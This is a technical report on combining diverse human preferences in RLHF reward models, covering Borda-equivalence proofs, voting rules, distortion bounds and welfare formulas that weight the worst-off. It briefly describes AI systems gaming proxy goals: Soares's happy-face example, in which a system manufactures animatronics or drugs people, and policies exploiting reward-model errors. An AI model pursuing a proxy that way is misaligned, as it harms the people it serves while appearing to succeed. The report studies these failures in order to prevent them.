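# Combining Many People's Preferences in Value Learning, and How to Weigh the Worst-Off

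## The problem, the basic terms and an example in numbers

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer its objective from people's choices, ratings or statements, instead of having a programmer write it down. The *Value Learning* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, traces the proposal to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Dewey suggested an agent that considers many possible goals and weights each by its probability, given what the agent has observed so far.

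The usual argument for value learning is that goals simple enough to write down go wrong when a capable system pursues them. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, discusses an earlier proposal to train a program to recognise happy faces, voices and gestures, then build a powerful system that produces as many of those signals as it can. The signals don't have to come from living people, so the easiest way to get a high score is to manufacture vast numbers of animatronic figures. If animatronics were banned, the system would turn to another method, such as drugging people. Soares compares value learning to image recognition, where a program learns to recognise cats from labelled examples instead of a written definition. He also warns that a set of examples can omit the same things a written goal omits.

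*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes the standard set-up as one human who reveals values through behaviour and one AI system that forms a representation of them. Even then the representation can be wrong, because many different values fit the same behaviour. Having several people adds a problem that better inference does not solve. Suppose a chatbot's developers had a perfect record of what every user wants it to do with questions about dangerous doses of common medicines. Nurses want it to give the dose, but parents of teenagers in distress want it to withhold that information. The chatbot cannot tell who is typing, so it must treat everyone the same way, and the record does not determine which way that should be. Soares ended his paper by asking how to resolve conflicting preferences, and left the question to philosophy.

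### From comparisons to behaviour

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps Soares's name for the problem and includes inferring rewards from human feedback among the methods for it. For language models, the best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) called RLHF the leading AI companies' primary strategy for making models more capable and controllable. RLHF starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and, usually, from example answers written by people, and then proceeds in three steps.

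First, a labeller sees a prompt with two or more responses and marks the one they prefer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried asking for absolute scores and found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. In the paper's synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

The developers then fit a reward model, a learned function that scores a response as people are predicted to judge it. They usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of their difference in reward. With r(a) and r(b) as the scores of two responses to the same prompt:

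P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that voters in an election choose from a fixed list of candidates, while a reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, using judgments from evaluators who each saw only a few.

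Finally the developers train the policy, which is the rule by which a model chooses its responses, possibly at random, so that it scores well on the reward model. They subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, a response y to a prompt x earns

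r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the model being trained, ρ(y|x) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response ten times as likely, the penalty is about 2.3β. The average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over the model's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so engineers call this a KL penalty.

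The strength of the penalty, β, also matters for disagreement, because a weak penalty can turn a modest preference in the comparisons into near-certainty in the model's behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the ideal end point of training, in which the odds between two responses change by a factor of exp(reward gap / β). A reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% preference. For that gap, the factor is 1.6 when β is 1 and 148 when β is 0.1.

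Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 with a team of 40 contractors and comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Labellers preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. But the paper acknowledges that the procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the labellers and the researchers, rather than to human values in general. Labellers who had supplied no training data liked the results about as much. That is some evidence that the original team's preferences were not unusual, but a second group of labellers is still a small sample of the people a chatbot affects. Ouyang and colleagues also left open how the models perform where people disagree.

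People disagree even on mild questions. Ziegler and colleagues themselves picked the best of four texts, judging either positive tone or quality as a summary, and agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on tone and 46% on summaries. Halpern and colleagues note that RLHF as usually practised treats such conflicts as noise around one true answer. It still gives each response a single score, and in the idealised case these scores rank responses by the Borda rule, meaning how often people prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative.

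### Utility, and three rules for combining it

Social choice theory studies how individual preferences become collective decisions. We need a few of its terms to ask whether another way of combining preferences would be better.

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person or group. If it is ordinal, only the order of the numbers has meaning, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 give the same information about three outcomes. If it is cardinal, the sizes of the differences also have meaning, so one can say that one change helps somebody twice as much as another. If only people's rankings are known, majority votes may not settle which option a group prefers. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century example of three people who rank three options so that one majority prefers the first to the second, another prefers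 the second to the third, and another prefers the third to the first. Knowing how strong each person's preferences are could settle the choice, but somebody would have to measure that strength and compare it between people.

A social welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's utilities into one score for an outcome. (The economist Kenneth Arrow used the term more narrowly, for a rule that turns individual rankings into a complete and transitive collective ranking. Conitzer and colleagues speak of both ordinal and cardinal social welfare functions.) The utilitarian rule chooses the outcome with the highest average utility, which for a fixed set of people is also the one with the highest total. Maximin scores an outcome by its lowest utility alone, so it chooses the outcome in which the worst-off person or group has the most. Strict equality chooses the outcome with the smallest differences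 between people, even if everyone has less than in another outcome.

Machine-learning papers often use "egalitarian" to mean maximin. Researchers who run experiments on how people share money or goods tend to use it to mean a preference for equal or nearly equal shares. The two can lead to different choices, so a finding that people are, or are not, egalitarian in one sense does not carry over to the other.

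### Four policies for ten users

Suppose an assistant can follow policy A, B, C or D. Its ten users form three groups, and the members of each group are alike. The figures are imaginary and use a common scale, so a 4 means the same amount of benefit for everyone. In practice, such a scale is a large assumption.

| Policy | X (5 people) | Y (3 people) | Z (2 people) | Average per person | Lowest | Highest minus lowest |
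|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 1 | 7.3 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 3 | 6.4 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The average for A is (5 × 10 + 3 × 7 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 7.3, the highest of the four, so the utilitarian rule picks A. Maximin picks C, where the worst-off group has 4. Strict equality picks D, where everyone is equally well off.

The utilitarian rule and maximin disagree about the move from A to C. Each person in group Z gains 3 points, for a total of 6. Each person in group X loses 4 and each in group Y loses 2, for a total of 26. A utilitarian rejects the move because the losses exceed the gains. A defender of maximin replies that the people who lose points are still better off than Z after the move. The move from C to D makes every group worse off, including Z. Strict equality still favours it, but maximin does not. None of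 the three rules selects policy B, though others, such as Nash welfare (the product of everyone's utilities), can select a compromise of that kind.

Without the sizes, we have only the orders. X and Y both rank the policies A, B, C, D, and Z ranks them C, D, B, A. Plain comparisons would show that eight people in ten put A first, but not whether A is a nuisance or a disaster for Z.

### Choices that come before the formula

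Somebody had to choose those ten users, obtain their numbers and sort them into groups. Seth Baum (2020) divides this work into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what the views are) and aggregation (how to combine them), and argues that designers cannot hand these decisions to the AI system or to the public. Any process for deciding who has a say needs participants of its own. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) conclude similarly in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views moves the moral choices elsewhere, often to where they are harder to see.

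This is a good argument against developers who hope that asking the public will spare them any ethical judgement. It is a weaker argument against asking the public at all, because a developer who builds in a fixed moral theory must also decide whether it covers animals or future generations, as Seth Baum grants. Conitzer and colleagues, who favour social choice methods, expect wider input to make a system fairer and more widely accepted, and to lower the risk of missing something important.

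They begin from a stakeholder population, meaning every person or group whose interests the system will affect, whether or not anyone asked them. This population can be much larger than the set of users. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its passengers. Passengers may like speed, but everyone else lives with the pollution, and one study he cites found a 13% difference in energy use per mile between ways of programming such a car. Children and future generations are harder cases. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and future generations could outnumber everyone now alive. The choice of whom to count can change the result even of a rule that seems to protect the weak. Maximin protects only the worst-off among those counted, so if group Z is left out of the table, the lowest utility under A becomes 7 and maximin picks A as well.

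Even with the list settled, projects can rarely ask everyone on it. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a representative sample, elected representatives, or a system in which people delegate their say to others. Projects have mostly recruited through labour platforms and contractors such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. Small children, animals and people not yet born need a proxy to speak for them, which raises the questions of who appoints the proxy and how to check the proxy's answers.

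How often each person answers also affects what a system learns. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, and a vocal minority soon taught it obscenities that many other people did not want. Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe a hypothetical assistant that learns from past reviews at a large scientific conference. If every review counts equally, senior researchers who write many reviews dominate. Junior reviewers then get poorer help, use the assistant less and supply even less data. Giving each reviewer equal weight corrects the imbalance but makes the estimates noisier, because some reviewers have written very little.

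Another choice is whether to count each person once or each group once. Counting each person once lets a majority override a minority every time, even though it sounds neutral. Baum compares counting by group to the United States Senate, which gives each state two seats whatever its population, an arrangement its founders adopted to protect small states. But the result then depends on where someone draws the lines between groups, as it does with electoral districts. In the table, counting by group lowers A's average to 6.0 and B's to about 5.7. A still wins, but its lead shrinks from 0.9 to 0.3.

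Under maximin, whether the unit is the group or the person can change which policy wins. Suppose now that Z's utility of 4 under policy C is the average of its two members' utilities, 7 and 1. Maximin applied to groups still picks C, but applied to persons it picks D, because the lowest utility under C is then 1.

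## What a single reward model does when people disagree

Developers who fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons are using a rule for combining preferences, whether or not they meant to. In the idealised case it is the Borda rule, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the eighteenth century. The rule can't be the utilitarian rule or maximin, because both need the sizes of people's utilities, which choices between pairs don't reveal.

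### Pooling as a Borda vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeller's answer but is not an input to the reward model. The labeller's identity is hidden context, because developers usually pool comparisons without names. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda scores, assuming unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every response its own score.

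The proof is short in the version that Halpern and colleagues give. Fix one prompt. Write p(y, z) for the share of people who prefer response y to response z, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) for the logistic function, so that the Bradley-Terry prediction for the pair is σ(r(y) − r(z)). The Borda score of y is the average of p(y, z) when z comes at random from the pool of responses that people compare. Fitting minimises the average, over all ordered pairs, of

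−p(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score r(y) is zero, which gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of p(y, z) = Borda score of y

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

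Here the four policies A to D are four responses to one prompt, and all ten users compare every pair. A policy earns a point each time a user prefers it to another policy. The eight users in groups X and Y rank the policies A, B, C, D, and the two in group Z rank them C, D, B, A, so A earns 8 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 24 points.

| Policy | Borda points | Average win rate | Fitted score (D set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
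| A | 24 | 80% | 2.7 |
| B | 18 | 60% | 1.9 |
| C | 14 | 47% | 1.4 |
| D | 4 | 13% | 0 |

The pooled model picks A, the worst policy for Z. Its fitted scores match each policy's average win rate but not the individual comparisons. They predict that A beats B 69% of the time, C 78% and D 93%. These predictions average to 80%, which is the true rate for each of the three comparisons. All ten users prefer C to D, but the fitted scores predict that C beats D only 80% of the time.

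Training then magnifies the gaps. The scores of A and C are about 1.3 apart, so training multiplies the odds of A against C by about 3.5 if β is 1, and by about 300,000 if β is 0.1.

### Taking a majority vote first

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model, so a 6–4 split gets the same label as a 10–0 split. Halpern and colleagues point out that this step changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of pairwise majority contests they win. The ranking in the four-policy example stays the same, because A wins three contests, B two, C one and D none.

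*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two rules favour different colours. Five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so an ordinary fit favours red. But blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so majority labels favour blue.

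Maura-Rivero and colleagues find the Borda result counterintuitive, since most of the group want blue. A defender of Borda would answer that red is everyone's first or second choice, while blue is the last choice of two people in five. Whichever view is right, a preprocessing step that looks like cleaning up noise determined which colour won. Changing the loss function, the formula that fitting minimises, can also change the voting rule. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design losses intended to reproduce the classical voting rules Copeland or Kemeny, and test them on synthetic data.

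### Near-duplicate responses

A Borda score is an average over the other responses in the pool, so it depends on what those responses are. Developers usually sample candidate responses from a language model, which tends to produce the same answer many times in slightly different words.

Suppose the pool also contains six reworded versions of policy D, and nobody's opinions have changed. Eight users prefer A to each new version, so A gains 8 points per copy and reaches 72. All ten users prefer C to each new version, so C gains 10 points per copy and reaches 74. The pooled model now picks C. This helps group Z only by luck, since extra copies of B would have widened A's lead.

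Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit is not robust to such near-copies. By their definition, a method is robust if, when a near-copy of a response joins the pool, the two versions get nearly the same score and the scores of all the other responses barely change. Their fix weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. The seven versions of D would share roughly the weight that D had alone, and A would lead again. When they approximated both methods with neural networks, near-copies affected the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one.

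The repair requires someone to choose a measure of distance between responses, and it assumes that people's preferences change smoothly with that distance. A measure based on wording would put two answers about a medicine close together if they differed only in one digit of the dose, but nurses would not consider those answers nearly the same.

### A response that everyone prefers can score lower

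When each response's score can be set independently, the fit respects unanimity. If everyone prefers y to z, then y beats every other response at least as often as z does, and so has the higher Borda score. But real reward models must also score responses nobody has compared, so they compute each score from features of the text, using the same parameters for every response. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that the fit can then violate unanimity.

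They study linear reward models, in which each feature has one weight and the score is the weighted sum. Three responses from the start of their proof, a, b and c, show how such a model can go wrong. The labels and utilities below are made up. Each response has a level of detail and a level of accuracy, measured from a baseline. Six people value both features equally. The other four dislike detail twice as strongly as they value accuracy. All ten compare a, b and c, but nobody has compared a fourth response, d.

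| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Utility for the six | Utility for the four | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.5 | 0.54 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

Six people in ten prefer a to b, and six in ten prefer b to c, so the best fit puts a gap of 0.27 between a and b and the same gap between b and c. Response a has one more unit of detail than b, and b has one more unit of both detail and accuracy than c. Since the two gaps are equal, detail gets a weight of 0.27 and accuracy gets a weight of zero, even though all ten people value accuracy. Response d is more accurate than b but less detailed, so the reward model scores it lower than b, even though everyone prefers it.

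In this case the developers could have asked about d, but Ge and colleagues prove that the failure can occur even when the data include the unanimous comparison. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that their construction includes two responses that differ by a vanishingly small amount. The comparison between those two hardly affects the fit, and the weights that suit all the other comparisons rank the pair in the wrong order. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses. Using majority labels does not prevent the failure, because Ge and colleagues also show that every linear rule that uses only majority results sometimes violates unanimity.

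It is harder to tell how much this matters in practice. Perfect unanimity is rare, and developers often train the features along with the weights instead of holding them fixed. However, Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended the failure to richer kinds of reward model in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) report in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that Hollender and Kraiczy restored unanimity by reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers another partial remedy, an algorithm whose linear reward model violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the usual linear fit. The computation it needs when there are many responses remains a problem.

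Adding features does not fully solve the problem either, because preferences can form a cycle. Dong and colleagues give an example in which two-thirds of labels favour the first response over the second, two-thirds favour the second over the third, and two-thirds favour the third over the first. To match these labels, a Bradley-Terry model would need a score gap of log 2 at each step, but the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. A coarse reward model that cannot tell some of the responses apart avoids the cycle but loses real information. A finer model can distinguish the responses, but no set of scores fits the cycle. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

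### Welfare lost because comparisons hide intensity

In the four-policy table, the Borda rule and the utilitarian rule both pick A, but for different reasons. If A were disastrous for group Z, with a utility of −20 instead of 1, A's average would fall from 7.3 to 3.1, below even D's 3.5. But Z's ranking would not change, so the Borda points and the fitted scores would stay the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more realistic case. A company trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to American colleges, and it asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a programme for students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer other content. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which spares most customers a small annoyance, but poorer students may lose their way of paying for college.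 They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many it collects.

Real choices do carry some trace of intensity, because people are less consistent when they care less. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this to ask how bad the loss can get. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and assume that the person prefers y to z with probability

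σ( η · (u(y) − u(z)) )

η (the paper writes β, which this report uses for the training penalty) measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. When η is small, a strong preference produces a clearly higher percentage than a weak one. When η is large, people choose the better response almost every time even if the difference is modest, so the percentages show little beyond the ranking of the responses.

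A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means that for some population the method achieves a fifth of the highest possible average utility.

Gölz and colleagues first consider training without any penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that RLHF simply picks the Borda winner. Let

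f(η) = (η / 2) · (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

If each person supplies only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below f(η). RLHF's distortion is at most f(η) squared and, for large η, at least about η, so its worst case grows somewhere between linearly and quadratically in η.

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion that no rule can avoid | Upper bound for RLHF |
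|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The unavoidable part arises when a few people care a great deal. Suppose η = 5 and about 9% of people value one response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 91% value that response at 0 and everything else at 0.04. The minority almost always choose their favourite and the majority are close to indifferent, so every comparison comes out 50–50. The minority's favourite has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other response, but it can't be identified from the pooled data. The worst case for maximal lotteries, a randomised voting rule, is no higher than this unavoidable level, while the worst case for RLHF is higher.

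The results get much worse once the penalty returns. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially in η. In their example, nearly all comparisons involve a popular response c, so the reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of accuracy on the rare ones between a and b. But the starting model almost never produces c, and the penalty prevents training from changing that. This leaves a and b, whose relative scores are the least reliable, and the trained policy favors the one with far lower average utility. If developers select the two responses in a pair jointly instead of drawing each one independently, the distortion can be unbounded.

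These are worst cases, and the exponential one depends on comparing very different responses from those the starting model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match. The question is still active: Oko and colleagues gave a 2026 follow-up paper the subtitle *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*. Distortion also concerns average utility alone, so even a perfect value of 1 would promise nothing to the worst-off. (Chakraborty and colleagues, in their 2024 work on MaxMin-RLHF, prove a separate limit on how well a single reward can serve a minority.)

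### Two experiments with pooled data

Worst-case theorems don't show how much pooling harms anyone in an ordinary dataset. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical, formal answers of 40 to 60 words. Raters followed their group's taste 80% to 85% of the time. They produced 971 comparisons on 20 prompts, and the study held out a quarter of the raters for testing.

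A single reward model fitted to everybody predicted 46.9% of the test choices correctly. Its accuracy was 56.2% for the best-served group and 41.2% and 40.3% for the other two, a gap of 15.9 percentage points between the highest and lowest. The researchers then sorted the comparisons into three clusters without using the group labels and fitted a separate model to each cluster. Overall accuracy rose to 67.9%. Accuracy for the three groups rose to 63.5%, 68.8% and 73.1%, and the gap narrowed to 9.6 points.

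Gopinadh and colleagues found that a pooled reward model can serve groups of equal size very unequally. They conclude that majority preferences dominate such a model, but their design does not quite support this, because the group they call the majority had 20 raters, the same as each of the two "minorities". The pooled model also did slightly worse than a coin toss, the test group was only about 15 simulated raters, and nobody trained a chatbot on the resulting rewards. The study therefore demonstrates a mechanism but is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a commercial system.

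Siththaranjan and colleagues used human comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic, in which the disagreement came from giving annotators two different sets of instructions. In half of the comparisons, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the more harmful response higher. The helpfulness model did so 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7%, and the pooled model 25.1%. Pooling had some benefit, because the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging which answers were helpful. But in a quarter of the jailbreak pairs, the pooled model put helpfulness ahead of safety when safety should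 have taken priority.

The same paper suggests a way to notice such conflicts. Its method fits a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number, and a wide range is a sign that labellers were judging by different standards. The text itself explained 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. Judging responses by the low end of the range cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4% in the best version, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The method requires no record of who gave which label. Developers can use it to learn that people disagree about a response, but not who those people are or how much is at stake for them.

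### When the Borda rule is a reasonable choice

Defenders of Borda argue mainly that it rewards broad acceptability. A response does well if most people rank it fairly high against most alternatives, even if few love it, and does badly if it divides people. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for consensus over narrow majorities. This is attractive for an assistant that must give everyone the same answer. Critics usually object that Borda also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

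Whether the Borda rule helps a minority depends on the minority's size and on the other options in the pool. It did not help Z in the four-policy example, because eight people in ten shared one ranking and Z had too few votes to move the result towards a compromise. Now suppose 45 of 100 users share Z's ranking. A gets 165 points, B 155, C 190 and D 90, so the Borda rule picks C, Z's favourite. A would still win under majority labels, by 55 to 45 against each other option. With these rankings, the Borda rule protects a minority that majority rule would ignore, but only if that minority exceeds 40% of users.

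Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda and the utilitarian rule produce the same ranking if people's departures from the average utility are random, independent from one response to the next, and similarly spread for every response. These conditions may roughly hold when labellers judge the quality of a summary and differ mainly through carelessness or mood. They fail in the Pell Grant case because the departures follow income and are far larger for one response than for the others.

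Finally, the rule caps everyone's influence. Each user in the four-policy example gives out exactly six points, however strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can be a safeguard, since a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But the cap is also why the chatbot stops mentioning the grant that some students need.

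## Choosing a rule for combining welfare

If developers know how much each policy benefits each group, and can compare those benefits between people, they can replace the Borda rule with one that accounts for the size of gains and losses. They then have to decide how much extra weight to give gains for people who are badly off.

### A formula with adjustable priority for the worst-off

One family of formulas, the power means, covers the utilitarian rule, maximin and a range of positions between them. Write u_i for the utility of group i and w_i for that group's share of the population. The score of a policy is

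W_p = (w_1 · u_1^p + w_2 · u_2^p + …)^(1/p)

The designer chooses the number p. With p = 1, the score is the average utility, which gives the utilitarian rule. As p approaches 0, the score approaches the geometric mean, u_1^w_1 · u_2^w_2 · …, which ranks policies in the same order as Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities. As p falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the lowest utility, which gives maximin. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that only power means satisfy a certain set of axioms. Two of these axioms are that raising somebody's utility never lowers the score, and that multiplying everyone's utility by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

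For the four policies and ten users, the scores are:

| p | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 7.30 | 6.40 | 5.30 | 3.50 | A |
| 0.5 | 6.63 | 6.23 | 5.27 | 3.50 | A |
| 0 (Nash) | 5.67 | 6.03 | 5.24 | 3.50 | B |
| −1 | 3.41 | 5.58 | 5.17 | 3.50 | B |
| −5 | 1.38 | 4.09 | 4.90 | 3.50 | C |
| minus infinity (maximin) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | C |

A wins when p is above about 0.2, B wins from there down to about −2, and C wins below that. D never wins, because C is better for every group. Multiplying the ten users' utilities confirms the Nash result, giving about 34 million for A, 64 million for B, 16 million for C and 0.3 million for D.

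The value of p determines how much a gain to one person counts relative to a gain to another. A small gain to someone with utility u counts (v/u)^(1−p) times as much as the same gain to someone with utility v. Under policy A, members of group Z have utility 1 and members of group X have utility 10, so a small gain to a member of Z counts the same as an equal gain to a member of X when p is 1, ten times as much when p is 0, and a thousand times as much when p is −2.

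The formula requires positive utilities, and for every p between the two extremes the winner can depend on where the scale's zero lies. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao et al., 2024) applies the same family to RLHF with several parties and adds a constant to every reward to keep the values positive. Comparisons cannot determine this constant, yet Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it can change which policy wins. In the four-policy example, adding 2 to every utility makes A the winner under Nash welfare, by 8.3 to 8.1. In bargaining theory, where Nash welfare originated, zero is what each person gets if they reach no agreement. If D is that fallback, A and B leave Z worse off than no agreement, so only C is acceptable to everyone. The winner under Nash welfare can therefore be A, B or C, depending on what the designer treats as zero.

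The utilitarian rule and maximin avoid this problem, but each needs a different kind of comparison between people. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists the classical results, which assume several standard axioms. If we can compare the sizes of people's gains but not their levels of welfare, the only option left is to rank outcomes by the sum of utilities. If we can compare levels but not gains, we can rank outcomes only by the lowest or the highest utility. The other rules in the family need a scale with a meaningful zero.

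### Maximin and group boundaries

Pardeshi and colleagues note that the weights w_i drop out of the formula when p reaches minus infinity. Maximin therefore treats Z's interests the same whether Z is two users in ten or two in ten million. At any finite p, Z's size still matters. If Z were 1% of users, with the ratio of X to Y unchanged, C would win only for p below about −7.5 instead of −2.

Since group size has no effect on maximin, whoever draws the groups can determine the outcome. Suppose the developers record only group averages and merge Z with Y. The merged group averages 4.6 under A, 4.8 under B and 4.6 under C, so maximin picks B. If they merge Z with X instead, Y becomes the worst-off group under A, B and C, with 7, 6 and 5, and maximin picks A. Three ways of sorting the same ten people produce three different winners, although nobody's utility has changed. The utilitarian rule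 picks A each time, as long as each group's weight matches its size, because merging groups does not change the total.

A defender of maximin can answer that the rule should apply to groups that matter morally, or to individuals. The first answer requires an argument about which groups matter. The second requires more data about each person, and because maximin depends only on the lowest welfare estimate, it is very sensitive to a single error.

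### Leximin, extra weight and floors

Maximin ranks two policies equally whenever they leave the worst-off equally well off. Suppose a policy E gives X 9, Y 5 and Z 4. E is the same as C for Y and Z and better by 3 for each member of X, but maximin ranks the two equally. Leximin fixes this by comparing the worst-off person first, then the next worst-off if there is a tie, and so on upwards, so it ranks E above C.

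Priority weighting keeps the sum but counts gains to the worst-off more heavily. It reflects prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Every W_p with p below 1 does this smoothly. A cruder version multiplies Z's utility by a fixed number k. When we move from A to B, Z gains 4 points in total and the others lose 13, so the move is worthwhile if k exceeds 13/4 = 3.25. When we move from B to C, Z gains 2 more points and the others lose another 13, so that move is worthwhile only if k exceeds 6.5.

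Another option is to set a minimum level of welfare, or floor, for everybody and choose the policy with the highest average among those that meet it. With a floor of 3, this rule excludes A and selects B, while with a floor of 4 it selects C. When the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups to agree on a principle for distributing income, most groups chose a rule of this kind. A floor is easier to explain than a value of p, and people can debate it in concrete terms, for example by proposing that no user should receive medical advice below a certain standard. But a small change in the floor can change which policy wins, as when raising it from 3 to 3.1 replaces B with C. No policy in the table meets a floor of 5, so the designer also needs a rule for that case.

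### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

The economist John Harsanyi gave utilitarians their best-known formal argument in 1955. His theorem concerns lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and it has three premises:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so the person ranks lotteries by their probability-weighted average utility.
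- Society's preferences among lotteries satisfy the same axioms.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent between them too.

These premises imply that society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. By the third premise, society's valuation can depend only on each person's expected utility. A coin toss between two policies gives each person an expected utility halfway between what the two policies offer, and by the second premise, society values the toss halfway between the two policies. The same reasoning applies to any other odds. Society's valuation is therefore a linear function of people's expected utilities, which means it is a weighted sum plus a constant.

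The theorem does not determine the weights. The ordinary utilitarian rule also requires assuming that everyone counts equally and that their utilities share a scale.

A defender of maximin has to reject one of the premises. An argument against the second premise goes back to the economist Peter Diamond in 1967. Suppose one dose of medicine can save either of two patients. Many people think it fairer to toss a coin than to give the dose to the first patient, because the toss gives both a chance. But if society is indifferent about which patient survives, the second premise requires it to be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing a patient directly. Someone who applies maximin to people's chances rejects this premise, because they prefer the toss, which raises the lowest chance of survival from zero to a half.

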